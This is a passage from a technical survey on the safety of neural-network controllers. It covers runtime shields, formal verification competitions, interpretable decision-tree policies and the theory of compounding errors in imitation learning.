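A shield also works best when the network is already fairly safe. In the platoon task, after a correction, the network often proposed another unsafe action at the next step, so the shield had to keep correcting it until the cars reached states the network could handle. The oscillator kept drifting back to the edge of the safe region under its network's control, so the fallback was needed far more often. About a quarter of the overrides in that task were unnecessary because the network's action would have been safe.

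Developers can reduce overrides by using a more complicated polynomial, which can describe a larger recoverable set, but the monitor has to evaluate the polynomial at every step. When Zhu and colleagues raised the degree from four to eight in the self-driving task, overrides fell by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%.

Shields are relatively quick to replace when conditions change. Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in cart-pole by 15 centimetres and kept a network trained on the shorter one. The network failed 3 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented those failures with eight overrides. It took about four minutes to build, whereas training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes.

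### When the model is wrong

The monitor's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as its model assumes. Suppose the floor is wet and the cart's brakes can slow it at only 1.5 metres per second squared. The monitor still approves the first acceleration, which leaves the cart moving at 5 metres per second, 7.75 metres from the wall. The cart now needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second even if the fallback brakes immediately.

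Engineers can guard against this by assuming the weakest brakes they think plausible. Zhu and colleagues do something similar by adding disturbances of limited size to the equations of motion. Both approaches shrink the recoverable set, so the fallback intervenes more often. A verified copy has the same problem, because a proof that it always stops in time would also depend on an assumption about the brakes.

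A monitor has the advantage of being able to use information that arrives only while the system is running. Yang and colleagues tested this with a small simulated wheeled robot. They trained a network to make a left turn in an empty walled area, then put obstacles of random size and position in its way. The robot detected the obstacles with a laser scanner. Every 0.2 seconds, a reachability tool called POLAR-Express calculated a region containing everywhere the network could take the robot over the next ten steps. If the region overlapped an obstacle, a fallback took over and steered around it. To prove the network safe beforehand, a developer would have had to cover every possible arrangement of obstacles.

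### Whether the fallback can act in time

The monitor has to finish its calculation before the next action is due. In the robot experiment, this ruled out the more precise settings of POLAR-Express, which took longer than 0.2 seconds. Looking further ahead gave earlier warning of obstacles, but it took longer and made the predicted region looser, so the robot sometimes switched to the fallback when it didn't need to. The fallback was in control 27% of the time when the monitor looked 10 steps ahead and 32% when it looked 30.

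Delays also reduce the fallback's margin. If the cart's brakes respond 0.4 seconds late at 5 metres per second, the cart travels 2 metres before it starts to slow down, which is more than the 1.5 metres it had to spare. Engineers have to account for such delays when they calculate the recoverable set.

For some machines it is hard to find a fallback. A cart can stop, but an aeroplane needs a fallback that can keep it flying. Yang and colleagues assume that their fallback always gets the robot safely around an obstacle. Their experiment shows that switching can work in real time, but without a proof about the fallback it doesn't provide the guarantee that Simplex is meant to give.

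Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raise two further objections. First, the network still has to run at every step, which can take too much computation for a small embedded computer. A copy that works alone doesn't need the network to run. Second, a shielded controller can't get past an obstacle that was absent from training. The shield can stop the network from driving into the obstacle, but the network hasn't learned a way around it, so the machine may get stuck.

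Yang and colleagues wrote their robot's fallback to get past unfamiliar obstacles, and it did, so the objection doesn't hold for every monitored system. But a fallback that can finish the task is more complicated than one that only avoids accidents, so it is harder to verify.

### Harms that nobody specified

A monitor prevents only the harms that its specification describes. One of Zhu and colleagues' tasks is to control blood glucose in a model of a diabetic patient, and the safety property is that glucose stays above a certain level. A network that let glucose rise dangerously high would satisfy this property, so the shield would not intervene.

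Anyone who notices the gap can add an upper limit. A harm is harder to deal with when nobody can describe it as a set of states, because the monitor then has no boundary to check. One example is a car that drives in a way other drivers find confusing.

A proof about a copy also covers only the stated property. But under a monitor, the original network still controls everything the specification leaves open, and it may be too complicated for anyone to predict. For the glucose task, Zhu and colleagues extracted a program that is a single linear formula with three inputs. An engineer could work out from the formula how the program responds to high glucose, even though nobody had thought to specify this. Simple copies therefore have an advantage, though it shrinks as they get larger.

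### Verifying the original directly

A developer who can verify the network itself needs neither a copy nor a fallback that shares control with the network. Verifying the network directly looked unpromising in 2018, judging by VIPER's timing comparison with Reluplex, but the methods have improved a lot since then.

The main improvement is in how verifiers handle neurons that may be on or off. Suppose a neuron's input z can be anything from −1 to 1, and the neuron is off when z is negative and on otherwise. The verifier covers both cases at once by bounding the output between 0 and (z + 1)/2. These bounds are straight lines, which are easy to carry through the remaining layers, and they give a range that contains every output the network could produce. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds.

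The range may be too wide to give an answer. At z = 0, for example, the upper line allows an output of 0.5 when the true output is 0. The verifier then splits the problem into one part where z is negative and another where it isn't. The neuron's output is exactly a straight line in each part, so the error at that neuron disappears. The verifier keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on running this approach on graphics processors.

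VNN-COMP is an annual contest that gives every tool the same networks and properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the most recent edition, held in Lisbon. The figures below show how the 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, did on six sets of problems in that year's contest. A problem is settled if the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample.

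| Networks | Parameters per network | Property | Problems settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | The system is stable within a given region | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system never leaves a safe set | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice meets a requirement over a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to an image don't change its label | 125 of 200 |
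| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to an image don't change its label | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft problems show how much faster verifiers have become. The problems originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

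Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every problem for the largest network in the table, but some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It did worse on transformers with a tiny fraction of the parameters, partly because every pixel could change and transformers contain more complicated operations. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems and left out the easiest ones, so the success rates on those two sets are lower than they would be for typical images.

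The quadrotor result matters most for choosing between a copy and the original, because stability is a closed-loop property with no time limit. The people who set the problem trained a small network to approximate the quadrotor's motion and joined it to the controller, making the whole loop one network. They also trained a Lyapunov function, so the verifier only had to show that the function's value falls at each step. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues found the leading verifiers ineffective for neural controllers over unlimited time. Direct verification can now provide such a guarantee for a small controller, although the proof is about the approximate motion, not the real quadrotor.

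Verifiers can also be wrong. A 2025 problem set contained 50 false properties, each with a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded differently. They hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

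### Networks in a loop

Without a ready-made Lyapunov function or invariant, a verifier has to track the system step by step. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that the network's output at one step affects its input at the next, so any looseness in the bounds carries over and grows. A wider range of inputs also makes the linear bounds less accurate, which widens the range further.

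A separate annual comparison covers this kind of problem. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the latest one in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Four tools worked on 12 problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the tools have to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front suddenly slows. In another, a network with 500 neurons has to drive a simple vehicle to a target within ten seconds, from a starting area only 0.05 units wide in each direction. Sasaki and colleagues say that existing methods still can't handle the very large networks in many real applications, and that reasoning about networks inside physical systems remains a key challenge.

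Controllers that work from camera images are even harder to verify, because nobody has equations for what the camera will capture next. One set of problems in the 2025 VNN-COMP, for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, avoided this by replacing the camera with a second network. This second network generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, and several tools settled all 60 problems. The results apply only to images the generator can produce, and a real camera may capture things on the taxiway that the generator never shows.

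## The case for training a checkable model without a teacher

Copying a network, monitoring it and verifying it directly all require a capable network. Some researchers think that developers can skip building one and train the simple model on the task itself. A proof about such a model would be worth as much as a proof about a copy. The disagreement is about whether direct training or copying produces the better simple model.

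### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of the common practice of using a black box, meaning a model that is secret or too complicated to follow, and training a second model to explain it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions about parole, medical care or credit should come from models that people can understand.

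Part of her argument applies to copies that explain the original model but not to copies that replace it. A perfectly faithful explanation would make the original redundant, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, users can't tell which cases those are.

The rest of the case applies to every kind of distillation. Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models have to be complicated. She says simple models usually predict about as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful quantities in a table. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Bigger improvements came from reading the models, noticing problems in the data and fixing them.

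Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for only three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The two models had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether a simple model can match a neural network.

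Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

She concedes that good simple models are hard to find. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(fraction of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Rudin also accepts that black boxes are useful for showing what accuracy a simple model should reach.

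### Many good models

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain why accurate simple models might be common. Datasets often allow many different models with almost the same accuracy, which together they call a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, some of its members are probably simple.

They demonstrate this with data on loan defaults from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven kinds of model, including an eight-layer neural network, had average accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. A decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%, the same as the network, and took 8.1 seconds to find. FICO had released the data for a competition on explaining black boxes, and the competition's organisers thought no accurate interpretable model existed.

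Rudin and colleagues attribute much of the effect to noise. Two people with identical credit records may behave differently, so no model can predict defaults perfectly. A complicated model tends to fit chance patterns in the training data, so developers have to simplify it to make it work on new cases.

A model trained to imitate a network loses this advantage, because the network's answers don't contain the randomness of real outcomes. The copy has to reproduce a fixed and possibly intricate function. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when people approximate an existing model, but generally not when they train on real, noisy outcomes.

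In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) make a related point about policies. A small decision tree has only a few splits, and imitation may use them to match the teacher in states where the choice of action hardly affects the reward. The best small policy may therefore behave quite differently from the best policy of any size.

The argument from noise applies less clearly to control. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says that the effect may be weaker in problems without noise, such as recognising objects in images, where neural networks dominate. Simulated cart-pole has no noise either, since the current state and action determine the next state exactly. But control tasks can still have many good policies, because several actions are often equally good. A developer can then choose whichever policy is easiest to write down.

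### A proof for mazes

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, use this freedom to prove that a shallow tree can be optimal. Their mazes contain k rectangular obstacles with sides parallel to the axes, and an agent moves one step at a time towards a goal. In two dimensions the proof goes like this:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangular cells, each either completely blocked or completely free.
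2. Show that there is always a shortest route that goes from the starting point to a corner of its cell, and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. Moving right and then up is as short as moving up and then right, so keeping to the corners costs nothing.
3. Calculate the shortest distance from each corner to the goal with a standard route-finding algorithm.
4. Build the tree. The first questions find the agent's cell by repeatedly halving the range of lines it could lie between. The remaining questions compare the cell's corners to see which gives the shortest total route.

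In d dimensions, the depth of the tree is at most proportional to log k + 2ᵈ, where 2ᵈ is the number of corners of a cell. With 1,000 obstacles on a flat surface, there are up to 2,001 lines in each direction. Placing each of the two coordinates takes about 11 questions, and choosing among the four corners takes three more, so the agent gets its answer after about 25.

The policy is optimal, so its simplicity does not reduce performance here. But depth measures only how long it takes to follow one decision. A verifier also has to handle all the end points, and with 1,000 obstacles this construction can produce about four million cells, each with its own branch.

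The result also leaves open whether reinforcement learning would find such a tree. The algorithm starts with a complete map and works out the best routes before it builds the tree, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover them by trial and error. The proof covers only one kind of randomness, in which a move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was. Mansour and colleagues note that nobody has found an interpretable policy that plays Go or chess well, or knows whether one exists.

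### Training a tree by trial and error

Training by small adjustments is difficult with a tree, because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on the action, and occasionally changes it completely. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, get around the problem with a method called SYMPOL:

1. Start with a full tree of fixed depth and write it as a single formula. For each end point, the formula multiplies together the answers along the path, which gives 1 if the state leads there and 0 if it doesn't.
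2. Calculate each answer by subtracting the threshold from the relevant input, putting the difference z through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and rounding the result. If the input is 0.2 above the threshold, the function gives 0.55, which rounds to 1.
3. When adjusting the tree, ignore the rounding. The rounded answer has a slope of zero, so it gives no hint about which way to move the threshold. The curve underneath has a slope of about 0.25 at this point, and the algorithm uses that instead.
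4. Run the tree and compare its rewards with the predictions of a separate neural network, the critic. Make actions that did better than predicted more likely, but limit how much the policy can change in one update.
5. After training, remove questions whose answers are already settled.

Training still uses a neural network, but the tree never imitates it, and the developer can discard it afterwards. Training a tree is less stable than training a network, because changing the question at the top of the tree can send many states down different paths. Marton and colleagues compensate by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on.

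They compared these trees with neural networks, and with trees distilled from the networks by a simplified version of VIPER. The distilled trees were up to eight questions deep. The table gives average rewards over 25 test runs. Higher is better, and the maximum for cart-pole is 500.

| Task | Neural network | Distilled tree | Directly trained tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
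| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −72 | −75 | −80 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −150 | −57 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |

The directly trained trees did much better than the distilled ones on the lunar lander and the pendulum, and about as well on acrobot and mountain car. They were also smaller, averaging about 50 nodes compared with 292.

Marton and colleagues blame the distilled trees' poor results on *information loss*, the drop in reward between the model the developer trained and the model the developer uses. On the pendulum task, the network scored −169 during validation, but the tree distilled from it scored −854 in the test. The directly trained tree scored −305 during validation and −323 in the test.

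Direct training avoids this loss because there is no conversion, but the resulting policy can still perform poorly. On the lunar lander, the directly trained tree scored almost 300 points less than the network.

Trees did better in small grid worlds, where the inputs are categories such as "wall" or "lava". In one, the agent had to find a gap in a barrier of lava. The directly trained tree scored 0.953, compared with 0.799 for the distilled tree and 0.760 for the neural network. On tasks like this, learning from a teacher could make a tree perform worse.

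Training without a teacher does not guarantee that a policy learns the intended task. In another grid world, a directly trained tree reached the goal every time, but when Marton and colleagues read it, they found that it only followed the wall and avoided lava. It got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava, so they retrained it with random positions. With a neural network, they would have needed to design the right test to spot the fault.

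### What a teacher adds

Bastani and colleagues reply that direct training can fail to find a simple policy even when one exists. If networks do better because they are easier to train, a developer can train a network on the task and then look for a simple policy that behaves similarly. This is easier because the network, as teacher, supplies an action for every state, while a direct learner has to work out which of its many actions led to later rewards.

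They tested this on cart-pole by comparing VIPER with *fitted Q iteration*, an older method that trains a tree without a teacher. Fitted Q iteration estimates a *Q-function*, the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. In this version, a small neural network estimated the Q-function, and the algorithm retrained the tree at every step. After 200,000 runs, the tree's average reward was 104.3 out of 200. VIPER's tree reached 200, and its run count included the runs used to train the teacher.

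The result is striking because a tree with a single question is enough for a perfect score, so the direct method must have failed to find a solution that trees can represent. But this was one easy task and one direct method, which was already more than a decade old in 2018.

Newer methods have closed the gap on cart-pole. On a harder version with longer runs and more randomness, SYMPOL scored a perfect 500, while VIPER's trees scored 457 or 480, depending on their maximum depth. SYMPOL trained for a million time steps, enough for only 2,000 full-length runs, although Marton and colleagues first tried up to 60 combinations of settings.

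Both approaches still do poorly on the lunar lander. VIPER's trees scored −200 and −169, worse than SYMPOL's −57, so a strong teacher didn't help. Either there is no good tree of that size and type, or neither method can find it.

Changing the type of tree may help. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) train trees that compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold at each split. They build a neural network that gives exactly the same output as the tree, so for tasks where the model chooses among separate actions, they can use ordinary training methods without ignoring any rounding. Their trees match neural networks on tasks with up to 10 actions and 32 inputs, and clearly outperform trees trained by imitation.

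Some of that gain may come from the more flexible questions rather than the absence of a teacher. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) distilled trees that can compare two inputs, and these matched their teachers on most of the tasks tested. Comparing inputs also makes verification harder, because the tree no longer divides the state space into boxes, though the regions still have flat sides.

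VIPER fits its trees with CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses one question at a time without optimizing the tree as a whole. Rudin and colleagues report that CART's trees are rarely as good as those from modern algorithms. A poor copy may therefore result from CART rather than from imitation.

Researchers can search for the best tree of a given size, but so far only for small problems. Xiong and colleagues report that an earlier exact method, OMDT, could handle roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and took hours to outperform VIPER on tic-tac-toe. Their own method is about ten times faster, but it also needs a finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

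A complicated model can also help with the search without serving as a teacher. For noisy data in tables, Rudin and colleagues suggest taking candidate questions from a large collection of trees trained together, then searching for the best single tree that uses those questions. The large model narrows the search, but the small tree learns from the real outcomes rather than from the large model's answers.

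## How errors grow in states the teacher never visits

A tree trained directly on the task practises in whatever states its own actions lead to, but a copy may never get that practice. In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, the developer trains the copy on records of the teacher at work and nothing else, so the copy learns only about states the teacher visited.

Suppose a skilled teacher keeps the pole in cart-pole within two degrees of upright. The records of its runs then contain thousands of small corrections and no example of a pole leaning at ten degrees. A copy trained on them may choose the right push 99% of the time in states like these. But a mistake may make the pole lean further than it ever did for the teacher. The copy has seen no examples of such states, so its next push is more likely to be wrong too, and the pole leans further still. Testing the copy on held-back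 records wouldn't reveal the problem, because those records also come from the teacher.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give an example from driving. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking a moment later, so a copy that receives its own previous action as an input can predict the driver's actions very well by repeating that action. But once the copy brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues think this happens because the copy relies on an input that predicts the driver's actions well in the states the driver visits but badly in the states the copy reaches. They consider this simpler than the explanation some researchers had given, that the copy confuses causes with effects.

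### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Take a task with T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In cart-pole, for example, each step might cost one point if the pole is down. Let ε be the fraction of steps on which the copy would choose a different action from the teacher, averaged over the states that the teacher visits. The steps below follow a proof by Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*:

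1. Start the teacher and the copy in the same state and expose them to the same random events. They pass through identical states until the copy first chooses a different action. The first mistake therefore always happens in a state that the teacher visits, where the error rate ε applies.
2. Add up the chances of a mistake at each step. The chance that a run contains at least one mistake can't be more than this sum, which is Tε.
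3. Assume the worst about every run with a mistake, namely that the copy pays the full cost at every step. That adds at most T to the cost of the run.
4. Multiply the two. The average extra cost is at most Tε × T.

If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

J(copy) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the bound is 200² × 0.01 = 400. But the total loss over 200 steps can't exceed 200, so the bound guarantees nothing.

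A copy with such a low error rate can fail completely. If it always gets the first step wrong but would match the teacher in the other 199 states on the teacher's path, its error rate is only 0.5%, yet it may never reach any of those states. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10 points, the developer would need an error rate of at most one in 4,000, or one in 16,000 if the runs were twice as long.

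That copy is an extreme case, but evenly spread errors can also cause large losses. If the copy has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step and can't recover from its first one, 87% of runs will contain a mistake, and the average loss will be about 114 points out of 200.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow with the square of T in some tasks. Lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), *Imitation Learning*, describe a simple such task. In each round the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and must press one of two buttons, marked 0 and 1. In the first round, the correct button is the one that matches the picture. In later rounds, it is the matching button if the previous correct answer was 0, and the other button if it was 1.

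The teacher never makes a mistake, so its last press is always the last correct answer. The copy learns to combine the picture with the last button pressed, and this rule fits the records perfectly. But after one slip, the rule gives the wrong answer in every round until a second slip happens to put it right. If the copy slips in 1% of rounds, its chance of being wrong in round t is

(1 − 0.98ᵗ) / 2

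The copy's chance of making a mistake is 9% in round 10 and 43% in round 100. Over 200 rounds it makes about 76 mistakes on average, although it slips only twice.

In many control tasks, it is easier to recover from a mistake, as in cart-pole while the pole is nearly upright. The bound also has to cover tasks where recovery is hard, because it uses no information about what happens after a mistake.

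### When cloning works

The main challenge to this picture comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They argue that the copy's total error need not grow quadratically with the length of the task if the developer trains it with a suitable measure of error and it can match the teacher exactly.

Their measure is the *logarithmic loss*. At each step, the copy assigns a probability to every action, and its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the action the teacher took. The penalty is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

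Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the total penalty for a run depends on the probability that the copy would have chosen all of the teacher's actions. Minimising this penalty selects the copy that makes the teacher's complete runs most likely. The resulting guarantee applies to complete runs, so we don't need to add up an error rate over T steps.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for a developer who has n recorded runs and chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is the teacher's own. With probability at least 1 − δ,

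D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

Here D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the copy's distribution of runs and the teacher's. If the total reward for a run is scaled between 0 and 1, the copy's average reward is at most D below the teacher's.

With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.01, D is at most about 0.06. In a task worth 200 points, the copy would lose at most about 12 points on average. The quadratic bound didn't rule out losing all 200. The formula doesn't contain T, so the limit would still be about 6% of the reward if the runs were ten times as long.

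Experiments also suggest that compounding errors are less common than the older theory might imply. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the standard benchmarks for imitation learning. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy, because the copy could represent the teacher's policy in all of them. The copies Foster and colleagues tested could also represent their teachers' policies, since they used the same network design.

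### Why a simple copy is different

*Misspecification* means that no model of the copy's type can reproduce the teacher exactly. This is normal for verified copies, because developers choose the type of model for its simplicity. A developer who distils a network into a small tree, for example, has deliberately given up an exact match.

Suppose a teacher pushes right when the sum of two inputs is above a threshold and left otherwise. On a graph of the two inputs, the boundary between the two actions is a sloping line. An ordinary decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate that line with a staircase. If the line is the diagonal of a square and all states in the square are equally common, a tree with 50 end points gets at least 1% of states wrong. Halving the error takes twice as many end points. No amount of training data can reduce the minimum error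 for a given number of end points. Panda and colleagues train trees that can test a weighted sum, and a tree of that kind would need only one test.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, distinguish misspecification from the errors caused by too few records or an imperfect search for the best copy. More data and computing power can reduce those errors but can't remove misspecification. Their examples come from robots whose bodies or senses differ from those of the human teacher. A humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to reach that point, in which case training it to imitate the second half would be useless.

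They conclude that a misspecified copy has to make some mistakes, and that the goal should be to make the ones that do little harm. The teacher's records show what the teacher did, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently, so the developer has to run the copy to find out which mistakes do serious harm.

Misspecification also undermines the guarantee for the logarithmic loss. Rohatgi and colleagues, who cite distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as one example of misspecification, proved that the loss can then select a poor copy even when a good one is available. The selected copy's squared distance D² can exceed the best candidate's by a factor proportional to T. The analysis by Foster and colleagues also includes a misspecification term that grows with the length of the run.

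To see how the loss can go wrong, suppose a developer must choose between two copies for a 200-step task. Copy A follows the teacher perfectly in 99% of runs. The other 1% start from an unusual position, and in those runs it gives the teacher's action a probability of only 0.001 at every step. Copy B gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.95 at every step of every run.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
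| --- | --- | --- |
| Average logarithmic loss per run | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Chance of matching the teacher for one step | 99% | 95% |
| Chance of matching the teacher for a whole run | 99% | 0.004% |

Copy B has the lower logarithmic loss, because the rare runs that copy A gets wrong add so much to copy A's loss. Choosing copy B would make little difference in a one-step task, but over 200 steps it almost never completes a run without departing from the teacher. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the figures in the table are already long-run averages.

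A decision tree with a single action at each leaf also has a cruder version of the same problem. It gives every other action a probability of zero, so one disagreement with the teacher makes its loss infinite. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest mixing a small share of the teacher's probabilities into the copy's when calculating the loss, which is easy for a developer who owns the teacher. This removes the infinite penalties, but the factor that grows with T remains.

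They also proved that some such factor is unavoidable for any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, even with unlimited data. The factor matters little in the example behind the proof, because the best candidate differs from the teacher by only 2⁻ᵀ. With 200 steps, the error is still negligible after being multiplied by 200. The result for the ordinary logarithmic loss is more worrying because it also applies to larger differences.

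A method that compares how well the candidates explain complete runs can keep the factor constant, however long the runs are. But it has to compare candidates with one another, which is impractical when there are very many. So even if a good simple copy exists and the records contain enough information to identify it, there may be no fast way to find it.

### How much the teacher explores

Misspecification doesn't always make errors grow quadratically. Spencer and colleagues argue that the growth depends largely on how often the teacher visits the states the copy will reach. They divide imitation problems into three groups.

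| Group | Can the copy match the teacher exactly? | Does the teacher visit every state the copy reaches? | Bound on the extra cost of cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Approaches zero with enough data |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε |

In the bound for the middle group, C is the largest factor by which the copy visits any state more often than the teacher does. If the copy is wrong in a fraction ε of the teacher's states, it is wrong in at most a fraction Cε of its own. The quantity u is the largest loss in performance that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Multiplying the number of steps T, the error rate Cε and the loss per error u gives the bound, TCuε.

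Suppose the copy visits no state more than five times as often as the teacher does, and a single mistake loses at most four points. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the copy loses at most 200 × 5 × 4 × 0.01 = 40 points more than the teacher. This bound is useful, unlike the earlier one of 400. If the visit ratio C were 50 instead of 5, the new bound, TCuε, would also be 400.

A very good teacher can make C large. If it never lets the pole lean by more than two degrees, any copy that reaches three degrees is in a state the teacher never visits, so C is infinite and the problem belongs to the hard group. A clumsier teacher, or one the developer knocks off balance while recording, provides examples of how to recover.

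Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks fall into the middle group. For these, they propose running the copy in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then using this information to correct the training on the existing records. In the hard group, they say, quadratic growth in error is inevitable unless the developer can keep asking the teacher what to do in the states the copy reaches. DAgger, the algorithm Ross and colleagues introduced, does this. Repeatedly asking the teacher is often impractical with a human but much easier with a neural network.

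### A copy that is right almost everywhere and earns nothing

Counting disagreements can be misleading even when the developer counts them in the right states. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example of this in which the states form a line and the agent starts in the middle. In the version below, there are 99 states on each side of the start, and a run can last up to 300 steps.

The prize at the far right is worth 299.5 points. One state before the left end of the line, the agent can move down to collect a prize of 300 points. If it moves left there instead, it reaches the end and gets nothing. The run ends soon after the agent reaches either end or collects the larger prize.

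The teacher goes left 98 times, moves down and collects 300 points. Suppose the copy is so simple that it takes the same action everywhere. A copy that always goes left follows the teacher's path until the last decision, where it misses the turn and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right does the opposite of what the teacher would do at nearly every step, but earns 299.5 points.

| | Always left | Always right |
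| --- | --- | --- |
| Points earned, out of 300 | 0 | 299.5 |
| Agreement with the teacher in the teacher's states | 98 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Agreement with the teacher in the copy's own states | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Points given up, averaged over 300 steps | 1 | 0.0017 |
| Most points given up by a single action | 300 | 0.5 |

A developer who chose the copy that agrees with the teacher most often would pick the one that gets no reward. Measuring agreement in the states the copy itself visits doesn't help, because that copy still disagrees with the teacher only once.

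The state where the teacher moves down is a *critical state*, one in which a wrong action loses much of the future reward. To account for such states, Bastani and colleagues weight each action by the reward it loses. They use the teacher's Q-function to calculate the reward the teacher would earn from the current state, then subtract the reward it would earn if it took over just after the copy's action.

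When the copy goes right, it gives up nothing at first, because the teacher could still turn round and collect the 300 points in time. It gives up half a point only on the last move, which ends the run with the smaller prize. When the copy goes left, it also gives up nothing until the critical state, where it loses all 300. In general, the points given up over the copy's own runs add up, on average, to exactly the difference in performance between the teacher and the copy.

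Randomness can also make fidelity misleadingly low. Syed and Schapire describe a teacher that chooses at random between two equally good actions in every state. A copy that always picks the same one of the two differs from the teacher half the time but performs just as well.

### What a fidelity score has to state

A "99% fidelity" figure means little unless the developer says whether it was measured in states the teacher visits or states the copy visits. If it was measured in the teacher's states, the quadratic bound gives a guarantee only when the error rate is below 1/T, which is 0.5% for a run of 200 steps. A score measured in the copy's own states includes mistakes that follow from earlier mistakes, so it better predicts how the copy will behave in use.

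The developer also has to say how the score weights different errors. An unweighted count treats an error in a critical state the same as a harmless error. Weighting each error by the reward it loses avoids this, but it requires a Q-function, which for most tasks is only a neural network's estimate. The weighted score also reflects only what the reward measures, so it gives little weight to an unsafe action that the reward hardly penalises.

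Finally, a score can describe the average or the worst case. An average is useful for predicting typical performance, but it can hide rare disasters like those König and colleagues found in a high-scoring cart-pole tree. A worst-case figure gives a stronger guarantee, but establishing it requires a verifier. If no action loses more than 0.05 points in any state the copy can reach, the copy can't lose more than 10 points on average over 200 steps.

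## Querying the teacher about the copy's own states

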